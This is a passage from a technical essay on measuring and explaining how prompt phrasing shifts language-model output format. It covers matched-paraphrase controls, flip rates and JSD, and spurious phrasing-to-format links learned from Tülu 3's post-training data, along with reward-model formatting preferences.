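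A tester can deal with a compound treatment by narrowing the intervention until its remaining versions no longer matter, or by writing the cue in many ways and showing that the effect is stable. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much change rewording alone would produce, and count only change beyond that amount as evidence of the variable's effect. Their result is an average over the wordings they used, so it doesn't fully capture the effect of formality or gender itself.

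### A paraphrase of matching size

They compare the intervention with a matched paraphrase, which rewords the prompt without changing its meaning and alters about the same share of tokens. The sizes have to match because larger rewordings have larger effects. They measured this with the *flip rate*, the share of prompts whose answer changes after the edit. When Llama 3.1 8B had to say whether patients could manage their problem at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of its answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. Comparing a one-word intervention with a complete rewrite would therefore hide a real effect, and comparing a complete rewrite with a one-word paraphrase would exaggerate one.

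Yang and colleagues measure the size of an intervention by counting the tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces, and dividing by the number of tokens in the original. They then ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens, and send it back if it misses by more than half a percentage point, allowing up to 50 attempts. In one case the intervention changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

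Matching the size of the paraphrase to the size of the intervention works well only for small edits. In the main experiment, 153 of 157 paraphrases came within the tolerance when the intervention had changed at most 5% of the tokens, but only 43 of 196 did when it had changed more than 20%. Every paraphrase that missed had changed too little. If an intervention has no more effect than one of these smaller paraphrases, the negative result is convincing. If it has more effect, part of the difference may come from the larger edit. Format testers will have the same problem with cues such as formality, since changing them can require a new sentence. When the intervention changes the language of the instruction, no paraphrase can match it.

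The size of the measured effect can depend on which control testers choose. As an alternative control, Yang and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence before each patient's description, about a family member coming along to the appointment. On the question about managing at home, rewriting the description in an expressive style caused more flips than this control did, by 26 percentage points on the 8B model and 10 on the 70B model. Compared with the matched paraphrase, the rewrite caused only 17 and 2 points more. The effect looked larger against the irrelevant sentence because adding that sentence was a much smaller edit than the stylistic rewrite.

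Two rewordings can change the same share of tokens and still differ in other ways. Adding "Task:" makes a request longer, whereas a paraphrase usually swaps words and keeps the length about the same. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which compared the instructions that benchmarks wrap around a question, controlled for length by padding every prompt to a fixed number of characters and recording the remaining differences in tokens. A tester of "Task:" could also insert another short label in the same place, which would control for the position and the colon as well. Because that label might itself be a cue, it is safer to use both it and the paraphrase than to replace the paraphrase.

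With all the versions ready, the tester computes for each prompt

Δ_i = change under the intervention − change under the paraphrase,

and tests whether the average is above zero. For the flip rate, Yang and colleagues resample the prompts, always keeping a prompt's two results together, and see how often the intervention still comes out ahead.

Testers need to test the difference between the two edits' effects directly, because both effects can differ from zero while one is much larger than the other. Yang and colleagues instead test each edit separately and compare which effects are significant in one of their smaller analyses, which repeats a study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and four of those five also had a significant paraphrase effect. This overlap is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't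 establish whether the demographic effects were larger than the paraphrase effects.

### The size and direction of a change

The flip rate is easy to understand, but it misses any change that isn't large enough to alter the answer. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The likeliest answer is still "yes", so the flip rate records nothing. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. If P and Q are the distributions over possible answers before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

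JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_k P(k) log₂(P(k) / M(k)) + ½ Σ_k Q(k) log₂(Q(k) / M(k)).

It equals 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no answer in common. The change from 95% to 85% gives about 0.02.

Both measures ignore direction. A rise from 85% to 95% has the same JSD as the fall, and a flip to "yes" counts the same as a flip to "no". If the tester expects an edit to push answers one way, a *signed regression coefficient* is more informative. The tester codes each edit as d_i = +1 or −1 according to its direction and fits

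Δ_i = β d_i + error,

where Δ_i is now the model's score on the edited prompt minus its score on the paraphrase. Because d_i is always +1 or −1, the estimate of β is the average of d_i × Δ_i, or the mean change in the direction coded as positive.

Yang and colleagues show what this adds using 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias-in-Bios collection. They swapped the gendered words and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. The score was the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Changing a biography from male to female lowered the score by about half a unit in both models. A drop of that size lowers a probability of 50% to 38%, or 95% to 92%.

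This barely showed in the flip rate. For the larger model, the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, and for most professions the models' predictions were too confident for a half-unit shift in log-odds to change the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the smaller model's excess flips were no longer significant, but the regression coefficient still clearly showed the effect.

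An effect can therefore be consistent but barely change the visible output on a given set of prompts. The same half unit would affect format much more when the model is about equally likely to answer a request with a list or a paragraph.

### What survives the comparison

The first example in *Compared to What?* uses 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, chosen so that the patient's gender should make no difference. Swapping the gender flipped 14.9% of the answers of an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but matched paraphrases flipped 14.1%, a difference well within chance. For a 70B model, the gender swap flipped 7.4% of the answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, a small but statistically significant excess. These figures show that most of the flips would have happened without the gender swap, but they don't rule out that gender sometimes matters.

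The main experiment revisits MedPerturb, a study which concluded that patients' gender and writing style influence medical advice from language models. MedPerturb has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about the care needed. Yang and colleagues tried four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and using a "colorful" style with exclamations and words such as "really". Four edits, three questions, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures of change made 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, 5 were significant, all for the "colorful" style on the 8B model.

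Those five should be treated with some caution, because "colorful" edits were among the hardest to match with paraphrases of the same size. Half of their paraphrases reached at least 97% of the intended size. Yang and colleagues doubt that the other half explain the effect, but the mismatch does bias the comparison towards finding one.

A simpler check is to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly and see whether the edit changes the answers more than chance does. Yang and colleagues tried this with 10 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. The edit's effect exceeded the sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 were not significant on any measure when compared with the matched paraphrase. Repeated runs measure only the model's randomness, so they can't show how sensitive it is to wording. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may be due to the tests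 themselves, because they used different statistics and the paraphrase test was more demanding.

A method that rejected almost everything would also produce results like these, so Yang and colleagues ran controls. For the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?" This flipped 87% of the 8B model's answers and 96% of the 70B model's, while paraphrases flipped 3% and 0%. For the negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. Nothing changed appreciably, although one of the five measures on the 8B model fell just below the conventional threshold. In simulations with no true effect, the tests gave a false positive 4.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Almost any method would detect an effect as strong as the positive control's, so the biographies are better evidence that the approach can find a modest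 effect.

The weakest null result comes from DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. In the 70B model, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by a full unit on average, but none of the 14 changes of race, gender or age had an effect that the tests could distinguish from that of paraphrasing. The tests were unsigned, so they compared how far answers moved but not in which direction. If paraphrases move some answers up and others down by a unit, an edit that systematically moves nearly all of them up by a unit will look no different. A signed comparison would have been more convincing.

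### Applying the comparison to format

The same problem arises with the "Task:" label. Suppose the tester also writes a matched paraphrase of each of the 200 requests, and counts the answers that differ in format from the answer to the control prompt:

| Edit | Prose to list | List to prose | Flip rate | Net shift towards lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Task:" added | 24 | 6 | 15% | 9 points |
| Matched paraphrase | 14 | 14 | 14% | 0 points |

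The label and the paraphrase have nearly equal flip rates, as was the case for gender on MedQA, so flip rates alone don't reveal the label's effect. The difference is in the direction of the flips. The label turned 24 answers into lists and 6 out of lists, a net shift of (24 − 6) / 200 = 9 points. The paraphrase caused equal numbers of flips in each direction, so its net shift is zero. If the two sets of flips are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in net shift runs from about 2 to 16 points, which excludes zero.

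The flip rate measures how often an edit changes the format, and the net shift measures whether the edit favours one format over another. The net shift is the right measure for a claim such as "this label produces lists", because the claim is about direction. In the regression, d_i = +1 for every added label, and β is 0.09. If the tester also deletes the label from other requests, d_i = −1 for those edits, and a fall in lists there also counts towards β.

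Looking only at the net shift can also mislead testers. A label might turn 24 how-to answers into lists and 24 opinion answers into prose. The net shift would be zero, but the flip rate would be 24%, well above the paraphrase's 14%. A tester who sees a high flip rate and no net shift should split the results by type of task before concluding that the cue has no effect.

If testers sample only one answer to each version, the paraphrase's 14% might come entirely from sampling. They can solve this by sampling several answers to each version and comparing the share that are lists. They can also run the control prompt twice to measure the flip rate without any edit.

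Testers can also use the shares of lists in place of token probabilities. Yang and colleagues warn that JSD, as they mainly use it, requires the model's next-token probabilities. These probabilities reveal little about open-ended answers, and developers of closed models such as Claude do not provide them. But in their check against sampling noise, Yang and colleagues computed JSD from the answers, and testers can use the same method here. For each request, the tester takes 10 answers to the control prompt and 10 to the intervened one, and computes the JSD between the two shares of lists. The tester then shuffles the 20 answers into two random groups of 10 and computes it again, thousands of times. If the real value, averaged over all requests, exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones, the edit changed the format by more than chance. To compare the edit with a paraphrase, the tester should draw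 the same number of answers to every version, because small samples produce some divergence even when nothing has changed.

### Objections to the paraphrase

A paraphrase may alter the meaning. In a medical description, for example, a slightly different word can change how serious a symptom sounds. Yang and colleagues argue that such errors make their test conservative, because they inflate the effect of the paraphrase, which the effect of the intervention must exceed. This reasonably defends the effects they find, but it leaves more doubt about the ones they reject, since a bad paraphrase could hide a real effect.

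Testers may also underestimate how much ordinary rewording changes the answers if they rely on paraphrases written by a language model, because real users reword requests less tidily. Romanou and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases may make questions easier, either because they standardise the language or because models do better with text that models wrote.

Checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning doesn't fully rule out new hints about format. Romanou and colleagues had a model and human experts check their edits, and 99.8% of the cases kept all the crucial information. Their standard was that the correct answer must stay the same. By that standard, "What are the ways to get rid of moss?" would pass as a paraphrase of "How do I get rid of moss?", although "ways" arguably invites a list. Testers therefore need to check the paraphrase for format hints, just as they check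 the intervened prompt. Using several paraphrases of each request would also help, because one unlucky word would then matter less. Yang and colleagues similarly propose that future work compare an edit with a distribution of acceptable small rewordings.

A null result also doesn't prove that a cue has no effect. In the invented example, the flip rates differ by 1 point, but with 200 requests the confidence interval runs from about −6 to 8 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a fairly large one. A tester who wants to claim that a cue is harmless should decide in advance how small an effect would be negligible, then show that the whole interval lies within that limit.

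The choice of prompts can almost guarantee a null result. On one of the MedPerturb questions, the 8B model output "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions. Almost no edit changed the answer, and in simulations two of the five measures never detected an effect, whatever its size. A test of whether a label produces lists would have the same problem if the requests already got lists 99% of the time. A better test includes requests for which the model uses both formats fairly often.

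### When a language model writes the edits

When a language model writes the intervened prompts, the tester can use RATE, the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues, to cancel its unintended changes. For a casual request x, the estimated effect of formality would be

Y(R(x, formal)) − Y(R(R(x, formal), casual)),

where R(x, formal) is the model's formal rewrite of x and Y is the share of answers that contain a list.

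Testers can use the same rewrites to check the rewriting model. If it changed only the formality, making a casual request formal and then casual again should not change the share of lists. Any gap in that share between the original and twice-rewritten requests is an effect of the rewriting itself. Reber and colleagues found such a gap in reward scores when they changed the sentiment of answers and then changed it back.

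They also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. The length of a review should not affect whether a program classifies it as positive or negative. They selected sets of film reviews in which the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive, then estimated the effect of length on the classifier. The estimate from simply comparing long and short reviews changed greatly with the selection. Comparing each review with a single rewrite gave an estimate near zero, but it drifted as the correlation grew. The estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero throughout.

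The correction changed the results for answer length, one aspect of format. Simple comparisons suggested that several leading reward models strongly favoured long answers. The double rewrite gave much smaller effects, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the supposed bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. The extra step is also inexpensive. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60 in total.

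When the outcome is a share of lists, RATE's assumption that effects add up can't be quite right, because a cue that adds 15 points to a rate of 50% can't add 15 points to a rate of 95%. There is also no objective test of whether a rewrite is good. Reber and colleagues judged theirs by reading them, and say it took repeated attempts to find suitable instructions for the rewriting model.

Testers who use double rewriting still need a matched paraphrase if they report a flip rate or a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Accidental differences in wording between the two rewrites push some answers towards lists and others away from them. These effects tend to cancel in a net shift over many requests, but not in a flip rate or JSD, where every change counts as positive. The matched paraphrase shows how large either measure would be for a rewording that leaves the cue alone.

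## How does training tie a phrasing to a format?

Tülu 3's developers combined many collections, or chunks, of example requests and answers, each with a purpose, such as teaching the model to write code or to extract facts from a document. Murray and colleagues call this *chunky post-training*. The requests in a collection often share a phrasing and the answers share a style, so in the combined data the phrasing of a request predicts the format of its answer. The developers did not choose these links, such as the one between the heading "Context:" and one-word answers.

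If k stands for the collection an example came from, then in the combined data

P(format | cue) = Σ_k P(format | cue, k) × P(k | cue).

The last term is the share of requests containing the cue that come from collection k. If nearly all of them come from one collection, the cue predicts that collection's format, regardless of what the cue means. Supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards these probabilities because its average loss, −log P(answer | request), is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data.

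The collection is a confounder here, like the type of task in a company's chat logs. If somebody had replaced "elucidate" with "explain" in a training request, the writer would presumably have given the same answer, so the association in the data is coincidental. But a model that learns to use this spurious link to predict answers responds to the word itself, so changing the word changes the format of its output.

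Researchers have long studied a similar problem called *shortcut learning*. A typical example is an image classifier that recognises an animal by the background of the photograph. In that case the right feature is clear, because everybody agrees that the label should depend on the animal. Murray and colleagues argue that post-training data is different, because it shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely specifies exactly when. A coding dataset contains requests that should be answered with code, but not the similar-sounding requests that should be answered with a paragraph, so a model can fit every example and still learn the wrong rule for when to write code.

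Every example in such a collection can be good, so a reviewer who read the coding requests one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. Tülu 3's habit of sometimes answering simple questions with fiction has a simpler cause, since its data includes answers that are plainly bad. One request asks how to ignite a passion for reading in a child, and the answer is a story that begins "Title: Alex's Literary Adventure". A reviewer could catch that by reading the example.

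### Four links in Tülu 3

The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding collection, CodeAlpaca. Coding collections also contain a large share of the requests with very formal, elaborate vocabulary. When Murray and colleagues gave the model a language problem worded in a similarly elaborate way, it answered with code.

The evidence for this link is thin. The 85% is the share of uses of "elucidate" that come from CodeAlpaca, not the probability that a formal request gets code. A proper test would replace "elucidate" with "explain" in requests unrelated to programming, then count how many answers contain code. Murray and colleagues give an example instead of such a count.

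Murray and colleagues tested the link between LaTeX and sympy, the Python algebra library, more thoroughly. One mathematics collection, which makes up 6.8% of the fine-tuning data, has LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics collections. Sympy appears in 65% of its answers, which would make sense for a model that could run Python. In the test described in the first section, they added LaTeX, such as dollar signs around the numbers, to problems from another public set, MetaMathQA. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by half, and its accuracy fell.

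The percentages show how well a pair of dollar signs can identify a collection. Suppose, for illustration, that this collection supplies a fifth of all the mathematics prompts. Then

P(this collection | LaTeX) = (0.23 × 0.2) / (0.23 × 0.2 + 0.0007 × 0.8) ≈ 99%.

Suppose also that only this collection uses sympy, and that it does so equally often with and without LaTeX. Across all the mathematics data, sympy would then appear in about 64% of answers to prompts with LaTeX and about 10% of those without. If a model relied only on LaTeX, adding it to prompts would make the model use sympy about six times as often. Tülu 3's increase was much smaller, so the model presumably also relies on features that the edit did not change, such as the kind of problem.

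The link between extraction-style headings and short answers is the most instructive of the four because Murray and colleagues also tested a second model. Tülu 3's extraction exercises include an explicit instruction to answer "YES" or "No", so a short answer is correct in the training data. The restyled logic questions described in the first section used the same layout without that instruction.

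One can analyse the result as a *difference of differences*. Let L be a model's average answer length. The estimated effect, on a logarithmic scale, is

(ln L_restyled − ln L_original) for Tülu 3 − (ln L_restyled − ln L_original) for Qwen2-7B.

Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens, so its term is ln 0.3 = −1.20. Murray and colleagues describe Qwen2's change only as minor. If Qwen2's answers became 5% shorter, its term is −0.05 and the difference is −1.15, a reduction of 68%. Even if they became 20% shorter, the remaining reduction would be about 63%. Qwen2's accuracy barely changed, so the same calculation for accuracy leaves nearly all of Tülu 3's 14% fall.

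The subtraction removes whatever the restyling does to both models, such as making the questions harder to follow. It isolates the effect of Tülu 3's training only if, without that training, Tülu 3 would have responded to the restyling as Qwen2 did. That is a strong assumption, because the two differ in base model as well as post-training data. Another assistant built on the same Llama model would be a closer comparison, and a version of Tülu 3 retrained without the extraction exercises would be closer still.

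The experiment also had no matched paraphrase, so Tülu 3 might shorten its answers to a logic question after any large change of layout. A tester could check this by giving the same questions unfamiliar headings that change about as many tokens. If those headings also cut the length of Tülu 3's answers by 60%, the extraction style would explain little of the shortening. That result would surprise me, since general instability should lengthen some answers as well as shorten others, but the experiment can't rule it out.

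The fourth link has the best causal evidence. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in over 100,000 training examples, more than a tenth of the collection. When a problem has parts marked "1." and "2.", the answer contains the phrase 93% of the time. The phrase doesn't affect accuracy and serves no purpose, so the link is almost certainly spurious.

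Murray and colleagues tested this link with a data ablation. They retrained the model with the phrase deleted from those answers, and the new model never used it, which rules out the original pretraining as the source. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the new models used it varied with the mix, as the formula above predicts for a model that learns probabilities rather than a fixed rule. For the other three links, they report only matching patterns in the data.

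### Which of two cues a model learns

In real data, several features usually predict the same format. The extraction exercises have both distinctive headings and a distinctive task, and a model could learn to give short answers in response to either.

Fine-tuning experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, measured which of two equally predictive features the model relies on. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model to sort passages into two classes. One class contained only code with Spanish text and the other only English prose, so language and the presence of code predicted the class equally well. They then tested the model on Spanish prose and on code with English text, where the two features point to different classes. The model mostly classified these passages by language.

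The researchers repeated this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including formality, questions versus statements, capital letters and a single planted word. They found that they could give each feature a *strength*, s, such that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B,

where D(A, B) is the average log-odds with which the model follows feature A rather than B when the two conflict. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If language beats code by 5 units and code beats formality by 3, language should beat formality by about 8. When the researchers left a pair out and predicted it from the rest, they got the winner right 92% of the time.

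Language and "leetspeak" (spelling with digits in place of letters), both visible throughout a passage, were among the strongest features. Features that depend on what a passage claims, such as whether it contains a lie, were among the weakest. A model may therefore learn a superficial cue even when the intended feature predicts the answer just as well.

The researchers also trained models to write differently for the two classes, for example cheerfully or gloomily, which is closer to choosing between a list and a paragraph than sorting passages is. When one feature was clearly stronger, the writing style also depended on that feature, and preference training gave the same result as supervised fine-tuning. When two features were about equally strong, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, so even a full inspection of the data could not have shown which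 it would be. The researchers estimated a roughly 80% chance that their overall account is right. AI tools had run most of the experiments, and nobody had reviewed the code in detail.

### Sentence structure tied to a subject

A cue can also be more abstract than a word or a heading. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models associate subject areas with *syntactic templates*, which are sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb, a proper noun and another verb. They measured the correctness of answers rather than their format, but the mechanism would be the same.

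They crossed two factors. One was whether a prompt used the template that belonged to its subject in training or a template from another subject. The other was the wording, which had five versions. For the question "Where is Paris located?", they illustrate the versions as follows:

- the exact training wording
- synonyms in the same structure ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?")
- antonyms in the same structure ("Where is Paris undefined?")
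- random words with the same parts of speech ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?")
- a paraphrase with a new structure ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?")

A model that answers "France" to the nonsense versions may be responding to the structure, or it may have memorised that Paris goes with France. Changing the template helps distinguish these explanations, because the answer should persist if the model memorised the pair but not if it relies on a link between template and subject.

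Shaib and colleagues then created such a link deliberately. They took facts derived from Wikipedia, gave each kind of fact its own template, and fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model from Ai2, on 21,606 examples. The table shows the share of correct answers from the instruction-tuned versions. The figure before the slash is for questions that used their own kind's template, and the figure after it is for questions that used another kind's template.

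| Wording | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

Switching to another subject's template roughly halved accuracy at every model size. Replacing words with their antonyms had little effect as long as the template stayed the same. Random words ruined the answers, so the template's structure alone was not enough for the models to answer correctly.

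The paraphrases provide a rough check on whether any rewording would have had the same effect. In the 13B model, a paraphrase with a new structure lowered performance by 10 points and another subject's template lowered it by 54, which is good evidence that the borrowed template did harm beyond the effect of rewording. In the 1B model, the paraphrase lowered performance by 40 points and the borrowed template by 51, so most of the loss could come from a general difficulty with unfamiliar wording.

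The design also left the models little else to learn from. To avoid giving away the subject, Shaib and colleagues wrote every template as a neutral statement, for instance that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another, which could describe a country or an author. Apart from the names, the template was the only clue to which fact was expected, and its wording was so vague that substituting antonyms removed little information. The experiment shows that models readily learn a link from syntax to subject, but not that they would prefer syntax when the meaning is informative.

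Shaib and colleagues tested models in ordinary use on templates from FlanV2, a collection that fits examples into fixed instructions. In classifying the sentiment of tweets, with synonyms in the instruction, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.85 with "in-domain" templates to 0.48 with "cross-domain" ones, and GPT-4o's fell from 0.69 to 0.36. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.46 and GPT-4o's from 0.44 to 0.21.

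These results are much weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. Shaib and colleagues could not see which examples had appeared with which templates in training. Instead, they counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered correctly with its exact wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. A template that fails in its exact wording will probably also fail with synonyms, whatever the reason, so some of the gap comes from how they sorted the templates. They also call the GPT-4o results speculative, because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the model trained on FlanV2.

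### What later training and scale do to these links

Murray and colleagues tested whether the later stages of post-training remove accidental links, using the versions of Tülu 3 that Ai2 released from each stage. They added a cue to a set of prompts, measured how much more often the associated behaviour appeared, and compared this increase across the versions of the 8B model.

Murray and colleagues followed three links through training: short answers to questions in Malay or Indonesian, answers without an introduction after "Write a Python function", and a particular style of mathematical solution after a long, elaborate framing. Preference training with DPO and reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened or weakened a link, but generally didn't remove it. They found no simple way to predict these changes, though they suggest that the answers compared in DPO might explain some of them.

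Reinforcement learning with a correctness check gives two solutions with the same final result the same reward, whether or not one of them ends with "I hope it is correct", so it would not discourage that harmless habit. The survival of the sympy habit is more surprising, because the training included mathematics problems and made-up outputs often lead to wrong results. Perhaps those problems rarely contained the cue that triggers the habit, so training seldom penalised it.

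Larger models had the same links. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. Murray and colleagues compared the Malay link, the Python link and a link between character backstories and one format of mathematical solution across these versions. The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but all three had clearly learned the links. We would expect this if the links come from the data, since a larger model can learn the same frequencies at least as well.

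In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious patterns in training data to compare training methods. They trained Llama models of three sizes with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or KTO (a related method that learns from answers marked as good or bad). The pattern affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. In one mathematics task, for example, the correct solutions always contained the word "the", "number" or "in". The table shows average accuracy in per cent at each of these two shares for five of the nine tasks.

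| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, required word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics, all answers from 1 to 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Questions on a document, required word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Questions on a document, all answers "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
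| Following instructions, three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods do better in mathematics and supervised fine-tuning does better on documents. But those gaps are already present at 10%, so they may have little to do with the planted patterns, and the change within each cell is more informative. A required word barely affected accuracy under any method. Training data in which every correct answer was "no answer" severely reduced accuracy under supervised fine-tuning and did much less damage under DPO.

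Even that comparison is not quite fair to supervised fine-tuning, which made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, whereas DPO made one pass at 0.000003. DPO may look robust partly because it changed the models less. Accuracy is also an indirect measure here, because a model could have started putting "number" into every solution without getting any more of them wrong.

### Formats that reward models prefer

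Preference training can also introduce format habits of its own. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result to describe its effect. If training maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point π₀, the ideal outcome is

π(answer | request) ∝ π₀(answer | request) × exp(r / β).

An answer that had almost no chance before this stage will remain almost as unlikely afterwards unless its reward is enormous. This helps explain why later training tends to adjust the behaviors learned in supervised fine-tuning rather than replace them.

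The formula also distinguishes a general preference for a format from a link between format and phrasing. Suppose the label "Task:" raises the share of lists from 45% to 60%, and the reward then gives every list a bonus equal to β. The odds of a list increase by a factor of 2.7 with or without the label, so the shares become 69% and 80%. Lists are more common overall, but the label has the same effect on the odds as before. If lists earned the bonus only when the request was labelled, the shares would be 45% and 80%, and preference training would have greatly strengthened the link.

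There is good evidence of a general preference for structured answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of this preference may be due to length or other features, as with the French votes in Zilinskas and colleagues' study. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore also used the double rewriting from RATE to test models on pairs that differed mainly in structure. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time.

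The 65.5% and 89.5% figures aren't comparable, so the difference between them doesn't show that reward models greatly exaggerate human taste. Ordinary pairs also differ in quality, which often outweighs structure. In the rewritten pairs, little else differs, so even a small bonus for structure decides nearly every comparison. People who judged these pairs mostly agreed with the reward models, which departed from the majority view only about 15% of the time on structure, compared with more than 50% on jargon and vagueness. For short questions like those in the test, the preference for lists seems to be largely human.

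*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a similarly small difference in length, with preferred answers only slightly longer than rejected ones on average. But according to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), training on human feedback can greatly amplify such a slight skew. The problem was still current in September 2026, when *BiasReducer* (2026) introduced a test made of real comparisons in which people had rejected the longer answer, even though it had at least as much markdown.

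Reward models differ in the formats they favour. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists exclamation marks, length, paragraph breaks and bold text among the features that reward models can prefer. But Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, penalised exclamation marks, and emojis even more. It did favour bold text. In some kinds of conversation, it also preferred answers with three spaces between words, which its developers surely did not intend.

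In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) explain why reward models pick up such preferences. They divide the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. In their account, true quality depends only on the causal attributes, but ordinary training rewards a model for using anything that predicts which answer people chose. The explanation is convincing, but format is not always spurious. Numbered steps can make a recipe easier to follow, and then the format is part of the quality.

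A small amount of data can be enough to establish a style. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning collection to have a chosen trait, such as formality. In the next stage, they also added preference pairs for 5% of the prompts, with the trait in the preferred answer. Llama 3.1 8B then showed the trait much more often on separate test prompts. Because the researchers changed the data and trained the model themselves, this is direct evidence that the data caused a general habit, but not that training can tie a habit to a particular phrasing.

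The best evidence that the reward for a format can depend on the request comes from Wang and colleagues. They had three language models rewrite answers with and without a given format and compared the scores. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, adding a list changed the score from the Skywork reward model by only 0.02 on average, well within the margin of error. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30. A model trained against these scores would learn to use lists for how-to requests in particular.

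Many users would approve of the list, since a how-to guide usually consists of steps. The result doesn't show whether the reward model responds to the task or to the wording that typically goes with it. To find out, a tester could keep the task and the two answers fixed, reword the request so it no longer sounds like a typical how-to question, and check whether the list still scores 2.30 higher.

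## Does the model copy the style of the prompt or react to a learned cue?

Phrasing can change format because of accidental patterns in training data, but also because language models tend to continue in the style of the text before them. A casual question may get a casual answer because the model copies the user's register, without the phrasing being linked to a particular training collection. Anthropic's advice to write a prompt in the style one wants in the response relies on this tendency.

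The two explanations predict different results. If the model copies, the answer should resemble the prompt on the feature that the tester changed. A learned cue can produce a format that the prompt doesn't contain, as the links in Tülu 3 illustrate:

| Change to the prompt | Copying predicts | Format linked to the cue in Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar signs around numbers | Dollar signs in the answer | Python code that uses sympy |
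| Elaborate vocabulary | Elaborate vocabulary in the answer | Code |
| Headings such as "Context:" | Headings in the answer | One-word answers |

A tester should therefore measure how much the feature changed in the prompt appears in the answer, as well as the format under study. A model can both copy the prompt's style and react to a learned cue. Copying can also be unwanted, for example when a model carries a user's typos into a job application.

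A tester who has both the base and post-trained versions of a model can also check when the behaviour appears. Copying should already appear in the base model, whereas a link learned from post-training data should appear only after post-training.

### How closely models match a conversation

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, looked for copying in dialogues written by people. They took everyday conversations by English learners, film scripts and radio interviews, gave a model at least the first five turns, and had it continue as one of the speakers. They tested sixteen models: pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, in four sizes each. They compared each model's reply with the speaker's actual reply and with a random one from the same dataset.

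For length, they used the score

S = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the lengths of the reply and of the turn before it. If the previous turn has 20 words, a 10-word reply scores 1 − 10/30 = 0.67, and a 30-word reply scores 1 − 10/50 = 0.80.

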